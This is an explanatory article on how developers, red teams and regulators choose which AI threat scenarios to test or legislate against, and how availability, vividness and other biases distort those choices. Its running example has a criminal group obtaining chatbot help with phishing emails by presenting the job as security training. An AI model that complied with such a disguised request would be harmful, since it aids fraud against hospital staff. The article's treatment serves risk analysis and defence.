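# Choosing which AI threat scenarios to examine, and keeping vivid ones from crowding out the rest

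## What a threat scenario is and why there are too many to examine

Artificial intelligence (AI) can cause harm when people misuse it, when it malfunctions, or when it pursues goals that nobody gave it. The companies that build AI systems, the specialists who test them and the governments that regulate them try to work out in advance how such harm might happen. They cannot study every possibility, so they choose a few threat scenarios to test for or legislate against. Many suspect that these choices favor threats that are dramatic or recently in the news. If so, some dangers get more testing and legislation than the evidence supports, while duller ones get too little.

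### Scenarios, threat models and red-teaming

A threat scenario is one specific way harm could come about, described by a choice on each of several dimensions, such as the actor, the method, the target and the failure that lets the harm through. For example, a criminal group (actor) might use a chatbot to write emails that trick people into giving up their passwords (method), send them to hospital staff (target), and get the chatbot's help by describing the job as security training (failure). Replacing the hospital with a bank gives a different scenario. The scenario space is the set of all scenarios that the chosen dimensions allow.

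A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a particular harm would happen, which people use to decide what to test or defend. In the hospital case, the group collects staff names from the hospital's website, and the chatbot drafts messages in the style of the IT department. A nurse types a password into a fake login page. The group uses the password to reach the patient records, encrypts them and demands a ransom. Defenders can intervene at each step, and testers can measure something at each one, such as how often the chatbot refuses. The glossary entry *threat scenario* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes some of this structure in the scenario itself, which it describes as a set of separate events, linked to one or more sources and partly ordered in time.

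The word "threat" suggests an attacker, but some AI harms have none. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, therefore prefers to speak of modelling "risk pathways". Many people who work on AI safety also use "threat model" for accidents.

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. In the hospital scenario, a red team would play the criminal group and try one disguise after another for the same request. NIST defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and together with its developers. In practice, the term has often meant something narrower. *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces how public hacking events and product announcements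 tied the term to typing clever prompts into a language model. Red teams in cybersecurity traditionally do much more. The narrow meaning affects which scenarios teams pick, because a team that only writes prompts can only examine harms that arise in a chat window.

### How the number of scenarios grows

The size of a scenario space is the product of the number of values on each dimension. With k dimensions that have n₁, n₂, … nₖ values, the number of scenarios is

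N = n₁ × n₂ × … × nₖ

If the hospital example has five kinds of actor, six methods, eight targets and four failures, there are 5 × 6 × 8 × 4 = 960 scenarios. A ninth target would add 120 more, but a fifth dimension would multiply the total. For example, if the attacker can reach the model in three ways (an ordinary account, a stolen account or a downloaded copy), the total triples to 2,880. Ten dimensions with four values each give just over a million scenarios.

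The product is an upper limit because some combinations make no sense. For example, an attacker who runs a downloaded copy of a model has no company filter to get past. But even if nine in ten of that million dropped out for such reasons, about 100,000 would remain.

Chin's paper characterises catastrophic AI risks on seven dimensions, such as whether the harm is intentional and whether it comes from one AI agent or from several interacting. Six dimensions have two values each, and the seventh, whether humans, AI or both together cause the harm, has three, which makes 2⁶ × 3 = 192 combinations. Chin works through six broad risks. He chose three because leading developers already test for the relevant capabilities, and the other three because they represented distinct combinations and people increasingly regard them as credible.

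*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a much coarser grid that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy published in 2016. Its eight cells combine two timings (before or after deployment) with four causes (on purpose, by mistake, environment, or the AI system independently). The hospital attack and the use of a language model to write fake news for political gain both fall in the cell for deliberate harm after deployment, though they have little in common that a tester could use.

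The number of AI threat scenarios depends on which dimensions an analyst uses to tell them apart. Choosing those dimensions is already a form of selection, because two dangers that differ only on an unlisted dimension will look like the same one.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can often specify and bound the ways a system might fail. General-purpose AI, by contrast, operates in open-ended settings, and in their view current methods cannot handle the number of variables or their interactions.

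### What the catalogues contain

The largest attempt to list AI risks is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database that Slattery and colleagues built by extracting risks from classifications others had published. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that it contains 1,725 documented risks from 74 frameworks. Most of these risks fit into 24 subdomains, which are grouped into seven domains and range from toxic content and privacy to cyberattacks, environmental harm and AI systems that pursue their own goals.

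The first version, in August 2024, had about 770 entries from 43 frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). The total more than doubled in sixteen months because the repository added more documents, so it reflects how much people write about AI risk as much as how many dangers there are. Jackson and colleagues note that many entries overlap. When the repository covered 65 documents, Slattery and colleagues found that the average one touched on 8 of the 24 subdomains and none touched on them all, so a reader who relied on a single document would typically have missed two thirds of the subdomains.

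A smaller catalogue, *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), lists 13 categories of large-scale risk and 50 sources of such risk, drawn from 86 papers. It describes them without assessing whether any is plausible.

An entry usually leaves most of the dimensions blank, so a team can't treat the 1,725 entries as 1,725 scenarios and work through them in order. For example, Slattery and colleagues illustrate their coding scheme with phrases such as "AI may be used to create bioweapons", which has a rough method but no particular actor, target or sequence of events. In the 1,612-entry version of the database, 31% of entries did not make clear whether the harm was intentional, and 25% did not make clear whether it arose before or after deployment. The database also has no field for likelihood or severity, and Slattery and colleagues warn against reading a risk's inclusion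 as an endorsement of its importance.

The subdomains are broader still. Under the definitions in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the hospital attack could belong under fraud and scams, which includes blackmail, or under cyberattacks. Each of those labels also covers thousands of other scenarios. This breadth is a problem when asking people to rank the labels. Saeri and colleagues, who surveyed experts on the 24 subdomains, acknowledge that experts rating the same risk may have pictured different causal pathways.

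### Choosing what to test and choosing what to regulate

Selection happens in at least two places, which draw on different resources. Red-teaming requires specialists, access to models and computing power. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, gives an idea of how much is needed. It describes suitable evaluators as people who have a doctorate or equivalent experience relevant to the risk, have developed a recognised testing method, or have worked in the field for three years. They need enough computing power and engineering support and, where appropriate, a version of the model with most of its safety measures removed. Giving evaluators that version is itself a security risk. The chapter treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most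 risks and methods.

That period covers evaluating a whole category of risk, which can provide evidence about many scenarios. Still, if the 960 scenarios in the hospital example took one working day each, a single team would need nearly four years, and the model would be obsolete long before the team finished.

The same chapter lets the developer decide how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed they should be. Testers must then match the skill of the attackers in the scenario, so a developer that writes about a lone amateur will face a less demanding test than one that writes about a state intelligence service.

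Legislators and regulators have limited time for hearings and drafting, and they can enforce only so many rules. They can often work with less detail than a red team. For example, a rule that hospitals must use physical security keys for logins would block the password theft whether a chatbot or a person wrote the emails. But a law may stay in force for years, while a red team can revise its list with the next model. Some harms, such as a gradual concentration of economic power, are almost entirely matters for policy because a red team can't discover them by prompting a chatbot.

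CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* provides some evidence on where policy attention has gone. It used a language model to sort more than 950 governance documents by the repository's subdomains. Security vulnerabilities and lack of transparency were among the most covered, while AI welfare, risks from several AI systems interacting, and the devaluation of human work were the least covered. Governance failure also ranked near the top, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, which covers the same collection, includes a note that readers should disregard that result because the language model misapplied the category.

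### Availability, recency, vividness and the conjunction fallacy

People often use "hype" or "headline-chasing" to describe several different mistakes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The availability heuristic is judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A tester who used to work in a hospital can easily recall three ransomware attacks on hospitals but none on water utilities, and so rates hospitals as the likelier target, even though the three attacks may be ten years old.

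A recency effect occurs when people give the latest events more weight than they merit as evidence. Suppose an analyst is looking at a complete five-year log of incidents. It shows two voice-cloning frauds last month, and the analyst moves voice cloning to the top of the list, although the five-year rate has barely changed. Better records would not fix this, because the analyst isn't relying on memory.

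Vividness bias is giving a scenario more weight because it is concrete, detailed or emotionally striking. For example, two briefing papers might give the same probability and the same expected number of deaths, but one describes a named patient whose ambulance is turned away from a locked-down hospital, while the other presents its scenario in a table. If a committee funds work on the first scenario, vividness is the likely reason. The event doesn't have to be recent or even real, so the bias can also affect judgments about AI threat scenarios, many of which are hypothetical.

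The conjunction fallacy is judging a detailed event more likely than a broader event that includes it. Someone might rate "a criminal group uses AI-written emails to lock a hospital out of its records" as more probable than "a cyberattack locks a hospital out of its records". The first cannot be more probable, because every case of it is also a case of the second. If the broad event has a 10% chance this year and 30% of such attacks would fit the detailed description, the detailed event has a 3% chance. Writing scenarios makes this error easy to commit, because the details that make a story more convincing also make it less probable.

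Recency, vividness and ease of recall tend to occur together. A dramatic attack last week has all three, so watching a team react to it won't show which one influenced them. Telling them apart requires cases that lack at least one, such as a tedious software flaw that became known yesterday or a famous disaster from twenty years ago.

### What it takes to call a priority biased

The conjunction fallacy is the easiest of the four to prove, because the two answers contradict each other and no outside facts are needed. The other three definitions depend on a comparison. Judging whether something received "more weight than the evidence warrants" requires first establishing how much weight the evidence does warrant.

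Suppose the hospital attack happens on a Monday, and by Friday a red team has moved AI-written phishing to the top of its list. That might be a good decision. The attack shows that the method works outside a laboratory, and other groups can now copy it. It may also have done more damage than anyone had assumed. Recent events deserve extra weight where the technology changes quickly, because old records describe weaker models. But if the team had already expected about one such attack a year, it learned very little from this one, and the new ranking is hard to defend. An outsider who sees only the new list cannot tell which case applies. Given a prior expectation, one can calculate how much a single event should move a ranking.

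The standard can be a base rate, meaning how often a kind of event has happened in a relevant population or period. It can also be what happened afterwards, though a threat may have failed to materialise because somebody prepared for it. Experimenters can avoid needing a correct answer by giving two randomly chosen groups the same facts, presented differently. If the groups' rankings differ by more than chance would explain, the presentation caused the difference.

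The share of repository entries on each topic can't show whether a regulator's priorities are right. For example, interacting AI systems appear in only 5% of the documents that Slattery and colleagues reviewed and also rank near the bottom of CSET's policy mapping. Both figures measure how much people have written about the topic, so their agreement doesn't show that it deserves its low place. Harms with no track record may also have no base rate, so a critic who thinks a team has overrated such a scenario has to offer their own estimate, which is open to the same biases.

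## What a sound ranking of scenarios would calculate

The usual starting point for working out how much attention a scenario ought to get is expected harm, the average damage it would cause in a year:

expected harm = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Some cybersecurity analysts already divide risk this way. Analysts using Factor Analysis of Information Risk, a method Jackson and colleagues describe, estimate a probability distribution for each of the three factors and combine the distributions by simulation. For an accident, which has no attacker, an analyst would count the occasions on which the system could fail.

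Expected harm is an average, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $6 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $6 million. A government may reasonably worry more about the $6 billion, since a country can absorb many small losses more easily than one enormous one. The analyst can account for this by openly giving very large losses extra weight in the damage figure.

### Harm averted per unit of effort

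The largest risk doesn't necessarily deserve the next month of work. Suppose a developer can spend a month on either of two scenarios, with these invented figures:

| | Hospital ransomware | Voice-cloning fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 50 | 2,000 |
| Probability of success | 4% | 5% |
| Damage per success | $3 million | $20,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $6 million | $2 million |
| Share of the harm that a month's work would prevent | 5% | 40% |
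| Yearly harm averted by a month's work | $0.3 million | $0.8 million |

The month is better spent on voice cloning, even though hospital ransomware causes three times as much expected harm. The developer can do little about the ransomware, perhaps because the attackers could write the emails themselves, whereas a simple consent check would stop many of the cloned voices. The ranking can change as work proceeds. If a second month on voice cloning would avert only another $0.1 million, the developer should switch to hospital ransomware.

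A red team's work mostly produces information, which averts harm only if somebody acts on it. Decision analysts call the amount by which information is expected to improve a decision the value of information. Suppose a developer is considering a safeguard that costs $1 million. It thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model gives attackers real help, in which case the safeguard would avert $5 million of harm. Otherwise the safeguard would avert nothing.

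Without a test, the developer should install the safeguard, because 30% of $5 million is $1.5 million, which leaves an expected gain of $0.5 million after the $1 million cost. With a test that is always right, the developer would install the safeguard only when the model was dangerous, for an expected gain of 30% of $4 million, or $1.2 million. Such a test is therefore worth $0.7 million, and a real test is worth less because it is sometimes wrong.

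If the developer were already 99% sure that the model helped attackers, the same test would be worth only $10,000, because it would almost certainly confirm what the developer already planned to do. At 1%, it would be worth $40,000. Testing is most valuable where people are unsure and the answer would change what they do, so a threat that everyone already takes seriously may need a fix more than another round of red-teaming.

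### Detailed scenarios and broad categories

A detailed scenario can't be more probable than the category that contains it, because P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) and the last factor is at most 1. Each added detail usually lowers the probability, which can fall quickly over a long threat model. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, gives the example of seven independent events that each have a 90% chance of happening. The chance that all seven happen is only 48%. If something can instead go wrong in any of seven independent ways, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 52%. Laboratory experiments have found that people tend to overestimate the first kind of probability and underestimate the second.

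Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also make a scenario look too unlikely. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of three steps 90% of the time, while the other half are amateurs who pass each step 10% of the time. The average success rate on the first step is 50%, so an analyst who used 50% for all three steps would get 12.5%. The true figure is about 36%, because the attackers who pass the first step are mostly the skilled ones. Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how each event's probability depends on other events, can represent this dependence between steps. Jackson and colleagues note that some simpler cyber-risk models miss it, but that large networks are hard to compute and experts struggle to give well-calibrated probabilities for them.

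Many dull scenarios can together pose a greater risk than one dramatic one. If a dramatic scenario has a 2% chance of happening this year and forty dull ones have a 0.2% chance each, all equally damaging and independent, the chance that at least one of the dull ones happens is 1 − 0.998⁴⁰, or about 7.7%, nearly four times the chance of the dramatic one. A team that compared the scenarios one at a time would rank the dramatic one first and miss the larger combined risk of the dull ones.

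Whether the forty deserve more effort depends on what can be done about them. If each needs its own fix, a month on the dramatic scenario still addresses ten times as much risk as a month on any dull one. But if one measure, such as physical security keys for logins, works equally well against twenty of them, it is the better use of the month. Ranking defences rather than scenarios makes this easier to see.

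### How far one incident should move an estimate

A common way to update an estimated rate after an incident is the Gamma-Poisson model. It assumes that events occur independently at some constant but unknown average rate, so that the number in any period follows a Poisson distribution. The analyst's uncertainty about the rate takes the form of a gamma distribution with two parameters, a and b. As *Bayesian Analysis of Poisson Count Data*, an online textbook chapter, sets out, the parameters can be read as a count of earlier events and the amount of observation behind it. The prior estimate is a ÷ b. After k new events in t years, the estimate becomes

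(a + k) ÷ (b + t)

Take two analysts who both expect 0.2 events a year. One has watched for ten years and seen two events. The other has no record, and has borrowed the figure from a similar threat and trusts it about as much as one year of data. Their estimates move very differently in the following year:

| Prior | Before | After a year with one event | After a year with no events |
|---|---|---|---|
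| 2 events in 10 years | 0.20 | 3 ÷ 11 = 0.27 | 2 ÷ 11 = 0.18 |
| 0.2 events in 1 year | 0.20 | 1.2 ÷ 2 = 0.60 | 0.2 ÷ 2 = 0.10 |

A single incident triples the estimate of the analyst with the thin record. This follows from the model, though an outsider might call it an overreaction to the news. Records of AI threats are often thin too. Jackson and colleagues say that work on catastrophic AI risk deals with deep uncertainty and limited precedent. Old records describe weaker systems, so even ten years of them may be worth only a year or two of current data.

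The same analyst must also react strongly when no incidents occur. A year without an event halves the estimate, and if the one incident is followed by nine years without another, the estimate falls from 0.60 to 0.11. A team that moves a threat to the top after an incident and leaves it there through years without another can't justify doing so by saying it has little data.

It is also easy to claim afterwards that "the record was thin", because b is a matter of judgement and a small enough b justifies almost any jump. Writing down a and b before anything happens removes most of that freedom. So does deciding in advance what counts as an event, since an attack on a hospital might be the first of its kind or the thousandth, depending on how narrowly the analyst defines the category. The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful for AI. If a published attack inspires imitators, the rate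 has gone up, and the model's estimate will rise too slowly.

### Why the top of a long list looks worse than it is

The scenario ranked most dangerous will on average be less dangerous than its score, even if the raters aren't drawn to dramatic stories. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that when people estimate the value of several options and pick the highest, the chosen option turns out worse on average than its estimate, even if each estimate, taken alone, is as likely to be too low as too high. The top option usually ranks first partly because its estimate was too high.

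The effect grows with the length of the list. Suppose all the options are equally good and the errors follow a normal distribution. The top-rated of three options will look 0.85 standard deviations better than it is, and the top-rated of thirty about two, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. For 560 scenarios, the size of a list discussed later under systematic enumeration, the figure is about three. If every scenario deserves 50 points out of 100 and the raters' errors have a standard deviation of 10, the top scenario will score about 80 and the ten highest will average about 74. Those ten would look to a committee like a clear group of serious threats, though only rating errors separated them from the rest.

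A ranking exaggerates its top scenario most when all the scenarios are equally dangerous. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their simulation covers three options whose true values are evenly spaced. When the gap between neighboring options equals one standard deviation of the error, the top-scoring option is overestimated by 0.54 standard deviations on average, and it is actually the best 73% of the time. When the gap is three standard deviations, the overestimate almost disappears. AI threats surely differ in how dangerous they are, so a ranking of 560 would contain some information, but how much depends on how large the real differences are compared with the raters' errors.

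Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate toward a prior expectation, which here can be the average for all scenarios:

adjusted score = average + w × (raw score − average)

w = 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²)

Here "spread" means standard deviation. If the scenarios are all equally risky, the true spread is zero, w is zero, and every score becomes the average. If the raters make no errors, w is 1 and the scores stay as they are.

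The adjustment can reverse a ranking when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose the average score is 50 and the spread of true scores is 10. A well-documented fraud scores 75 with an error spread of 5, so w is 0.8 and the adjusted score is 70. A novel AI catastrophe scores 90 with an error spread of 20, so w is 0.2 and the adjusted score is 58.

The blogger titotal tested the same two weights in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), using a simulation of thirty charities. The evaluators' errors were four times as large for half of the charities, which were no better on average than the rest. Picking the charity with the highest estimate meant picking one from that half in 93% of runs, and the choice between the two halves was right about 30% of the time. After the adjustment, it was right 75% of the time.

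If all the errors are equally large, shrinking the estimates leaves their order unchanged. Statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in his blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that a person may choose well and still be too optimistic about the result. The size of the estimate still matters when a team decides how much to spend on the top scenario, or whether to drop ten others to make room for it.

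In practice nobody knows the two spreads, as titotal points out, because nobody sees the true values. If a few scenarios really are thousands of times worse than the rest, a formula built for bell curves will also lower their scores when those scores are right. Shrinking toward a common average corrects only for random error. If raters add 15 points to anything that resembles a film, the film-like scenarios will keep much of that advantage. A second, independent assessment of the top scorers, before anyone commits much money to them, avoids some of these problems.

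### Risk matrices

Many organizations avoid such arithmetic by using a risk matrix, a grid with frequency bands along one side and severity bands along the other. Each cell has a priority, often shown as green, yellow or red. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) examined the mathematics of these grids and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%.

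One problem is that a single cell of a risk matrix can hold very different risks. If "possible" means a 10–50% chance a year and "moderate" means $1–10 million in damage, an 11% chance of losing $1.1 million falls in the same cell as a 49% chance of losing $9.9 million, though the second risk has 40 times the expected harm.

The matrix can also get the order wrong. Suppose it marks likely, moderate events as red and unlikely, major ones as yellow. A 51% chance of losing $1.1 million, which is an expected harm of about $0.6 million, would be red. A 9% chance of losing $100 million would be yellow, even though its expected harm is $9 million.

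Cox showed that a risk matrix can do worse than random choice when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning common events tend to be mild and rare ones severe. This may well be true of AI threats, which range from everyday fraud to catastrophes that have never happened. He also argued that the matrix's categories can't guide spending on countermeasures, because they contain no information about what a countermeasure would achieve.

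Better design helps somewhat. The Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix*, a leaflet from Cambridge University, describes a matrix whose cells grow as the risk increases, which the UK government used in its 2020 National Risk Register. Members of the public who used this design to compare risks got 11 of 18 questions right. Krisper's *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) lists 24 problems and proposes replacing the matrices with fully quantitative methods. Cox instead recommends using them with care and explaining the judgements built into them.

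These numbers are hard to get for AI. Jackson and colleagues find few methods for assigning probabilities to catastrophic AI scenarios or for comparing their importance. But a team that can place a scenario in the "unlikely" band must have some range in mind. Writing down that range, such as "between 0.1% and 5% a year", shows how uncertain the team is and lets others check whether the uncertainty is wide enough to change the ranking.

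### Good stories and global risks

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks readers to suppose that films, television and novels shape their sense of which futures are realistic. People would then overestimate the probability of scenarios that make good plots, which Bostrom calls "Good-story bias". Humanity suddenly going extinct without warning may be much more probable than heroes defeating an army of robots, but it would make a dull film. Bostrom suggests that anyone who believes in this bias should raise their probability for boring scenarios and lower it for dramatic ones.

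Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, is more concerned with how detail misleads people. He suggests that they might pay more for diplomacy to prevent a nanotechnology war started by China than for a defence against nanotechnological attack from anywhere. The broader defence is more useful, but the threat it addresses is less vivid. He cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who complained that the US government was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot" terrorism at the expense of emergency services that could respond to any disaster. Yudkowsky adds that detailed reassurances mislead in the same way. If five separate conditions are supposed to keep a danger under control, the failure of any one may be enough to cause the catastrophe.

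Some of this follows from probability theory alone. A Chinese attack can't be more probable than an attack by any attacker, China included. A reassurance that depends on five conditions all being true is less likely to hold than it sounds. If two defences cost the same and work equally well against a Chinese attack, the one that also stops other attackers is at least as good.

The claim that stories have distorted people's priorities needs evidence. Bostrom's argument begins with "suppose", and he describes the data on how people misjudge risk as ambiguous. He thinks even firm evidence about personal risks, such as car accidents, would be hard to apply to human extinction.

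The bias could run in either direction. Films about robot uprisings might make an AI takeover seem more likely than it is, or they might lead an official to dismiss the idea because it sounds like science fiction. Yudkowsky argues that the availability heuristic can make unprecedented disasters seem less likely than they are, because nobody can remember one. He cites research on people living on flood plains, who seemed to treat the worst flood they had experienced as the worst that could happen.

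The argument also does not give the size of the bias. Someone who follows Bostrom's advice must decide how far to lower the estimated probability of dramatic scenarios, and could easily lower it too much. The advice applies only to probability, not to the estimate of damage. Severe harms tend to make better stories because they are severe, so an analyst who marks scenarios down for being dramatic risks discounting their severity, which is a good reason to examine them.

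In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, Roy-Stang and Davies (2025) extend Yudkowsky's list to the people who build, study and regulate AI. They suggest, for example, that someone who has just watched a film about killer robots might see AI as more dangerous, and that a film with a friendly AI might have the opposite effect. Most of their claims are about how biases could affect priorities, and they propose experiments to test whether they do.

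## Laboratory experiments on availability and vividness

Psychologists test whether memorable events distort people's estimates by asking about things researchers can count, such as words in a text or deaths in official records. Most participants in these experiments were students with no professional stake in the answer.

### Ease of recall

*Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) introduced the availability heuristic and tested it in ten studies with about 1,500 people. In one study, people listened to a recording of 39 names. Some recordings named 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men, while others named 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 people who then judged whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other listeners tried to recall the names and wrote down an average of 12.3 of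 the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others.

In a better-known study, 152 people judged whether K, L, N, R and V each appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. Tversky and Kahneman argued that this happens because words are easier to think of by their first letter. Paying people for accuracy did not improve their judgments.

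The letter study is weaker evidence than the names study. Only eight consonants are more common in third place than in first, and all five letters in the study were among those eight. Someone who knew only that consonants are usually more common at the start of a word would have made the same mistakes. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998) tested a wider range of letters in German and found that ease of recall predicted people's answers poorly.

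Famous names are easier to recall, but people also recall more of them, so either the ease or the number could have swayed the listeners. Schwarz and colleagues (1991) separated the two by asking people for either six or twelve examples of their own assertive behavior. Those asked for twelve gave more examples, but they found the task harder and rated themselves as less assertive than those asked for six. By the same logic, a team told to list twelve ways an attack could succeed might end up less worried than a team told to list three.

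### Causes of death

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) reports the experiments usually cited as evidence that people overestimate dramatic dangers. In the first, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, judged which cause of death was more common in each of 106 pairs drawn from a list of 41. They were usually right when one cause was at least twice as common as the other, but they made some striking errors. Strokes killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students thought strokes were the more common cause. Most students also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which killed about 20 times as many.

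In another experiment, 74 students estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause. These are the average (geometric mean) estimates of those whom the researchers had told, as a reference point, that motor vehicle accidents kill 50,000 people a year:

| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
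| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |

The students overestimated most rare causes of death and underestimated most common ones, whether or not the causes were dramatic. They put even homicide at less than half its true figure. Lichtenstein and colleagues call homicide overestimated because its estimate was high compared with those for other causes of similar frequency. Random error alone tends to make estimates of rare things too high and of common things too low, so the general pattern needs no special explanation.

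The researchers also counted the deaths reported in a local newspaper on 184 days. The newspaper reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, and never mentioned 19 of the 41 causes, including diabetes and breast cancer. After accounting for true frequency, people tended to give higher estimates for causes with more coverage, with a correlation of almost 0.6. Their answers did not improve when they were told about these sources of bias and asked to avoid them.

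In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) points out that the 1978 paper never tested statistically whether people misjudged dramatic and undramatic causes differently. He found two later studies that repeated both the estimates and the measurement of media coverage, one with 45 people in Germany and one with 85 in Switzerland. In all three countries, dramatic causes ranked higher in media coverage than in true frequency. People's estimates showed this pattern only in the American data. Pachur pooled the three datasets and calculated that the results were about seven times more likely if drama made no difference to the estimates than if it did.

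Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann's *How Do People Judge Risks* (2012) used Swiss data to compare two explanations, that people judge risks by recalling cases from their own circle or by the dread they feel. The number of cases people could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances predicted their estimates much better than media coverage did, and this kind of recall fitted the answers best overall. Dread mattered more when people judged how risky something seemed, or how much society should pay to prevent a death from it, than when they estimated how many people die from it.

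That distinction matters for threat selection because a committee can have accurate estimates and still spend its money on the threats it dreads. Pachur accepts that the media may influence what the public worries about, and his comparison of ranks could miss smaller distortions. Hardly anyone has a friend harmed by a new kind of AI attack, so people judging such threats may have little besides the media to draw on.

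### Imagining an outcome

Tversky and Kahneman speculated that people judge the likelihood of a one-off event, such as a war, by how easily they can construct a story that leads to it. They also speculated that one compelling story could stop people from thinking of others.

Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978) asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. People who had imagined a Carter victory were more likely to predict one. In a second experiment, people who imagined a good season for a university football team were more likely to expect the team to reach a major bowl game than people who imagined a bad season. Participants received no new information about the candidates or the team.

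Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely, when it is hard to picture. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some read about familiar symptoms such as headaches and muscle aches, others about vague ones such as an inflamed liver. Students who tried to imagine having the vague symptoms thought they were less likely to catch the disease than students who had only read about them. A workshop that asks people to picture each threat may therefore make a ransomware attack seem more likely and a slow concentration of economic power seem less likely.

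### Detailed events and the conjunction fallacy

In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters at a conference to estimate the probability of an event in the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14% and the second group's was 0.47%, although the second event is a special case of the first. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made the story more believable.

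The paper that reported this, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), is better known for a question about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who studied philosophy and cared about social justice as a student. Of 142 students, 85% said she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this mainly to resemblance, because Linda sounds like a feminist and nothing like a bank teller.

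Ease of recall can produce the same error. One group of students estimated, on average, that four pages of a novel would contain 13.4 seven-letter words ending in "-ing". Another group estimated 4.7 seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, even though these include all the seven-letter words ending in "-ing".

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (1991) argues that most of these supposed errors do not violate probability theory. On one long-standing view, probabilities are frequencies in a series of events, so the theory does not apply to a single person such as Linda. He adds that the error becomes much rarer when the question is about frequencies, as Tversky and Kahneman had found themselves. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of people gave the second group the higher figure. When they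 asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% did.

Other critics think people misread the question. Someone who sees both options may take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist", which would make the popular answer reasonable. This can't explain the forecasters' answers, because each of them saw only one version. The argument about single events doesn't help a committee much either, because a committee that would pay more to insure against the narrow event than against the broad one is wasting money however probability is defined. In 2001, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman ran experiments that both sides of the dispute had agreed on, and people still made the error in some of the frequency questions.

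Analysts can use the frequency format without settling the philosophical argument. They can ask "in how many of 100 hospitals would this happen within a year?" about both the detailed attack and the broad category, which makes it easier to see that the category includes the attack.

### What an incomplete list leaves out

Any list of threats needs a residual category for the scenarios nobody named. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, tested whether people give that category enough weight. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts a system's possible failures into branches. Theirs covered the reasons a car might fail to start, with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems, and vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems.

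One group saw the full tree and estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch. Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches missing. The causes on those branches now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have grown by whatever the first group had given them:

| Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|
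| None | 7.8% | – |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |

In the first of the shortened trees, people raised the residual category by 6 percentage points when they should have raised it by 39. Most of the missing share went to the branches they could still see, such as the battery, which rose from 26% to 43%. Asking people to think about what the tree might have left out helped only partly.

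Expertise helped, but not enough. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a book written for CIA analysts, describes a version of the experiment in which experienced mechanics raised the category about half as much as they should have.

People may also have reasonably assumed that a professional-looking tree included the main causes. Or they may have been unsure where a missing cause belonged and put a faulty ignition, for example, under "other engine problems". Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested both possibilities alongside availability. They varied the credibility of the cover story and had people generate causes and sort them into categories. They concluded that availability was a broad threat to such estimates and that ambiguous categories could make the problem worse.

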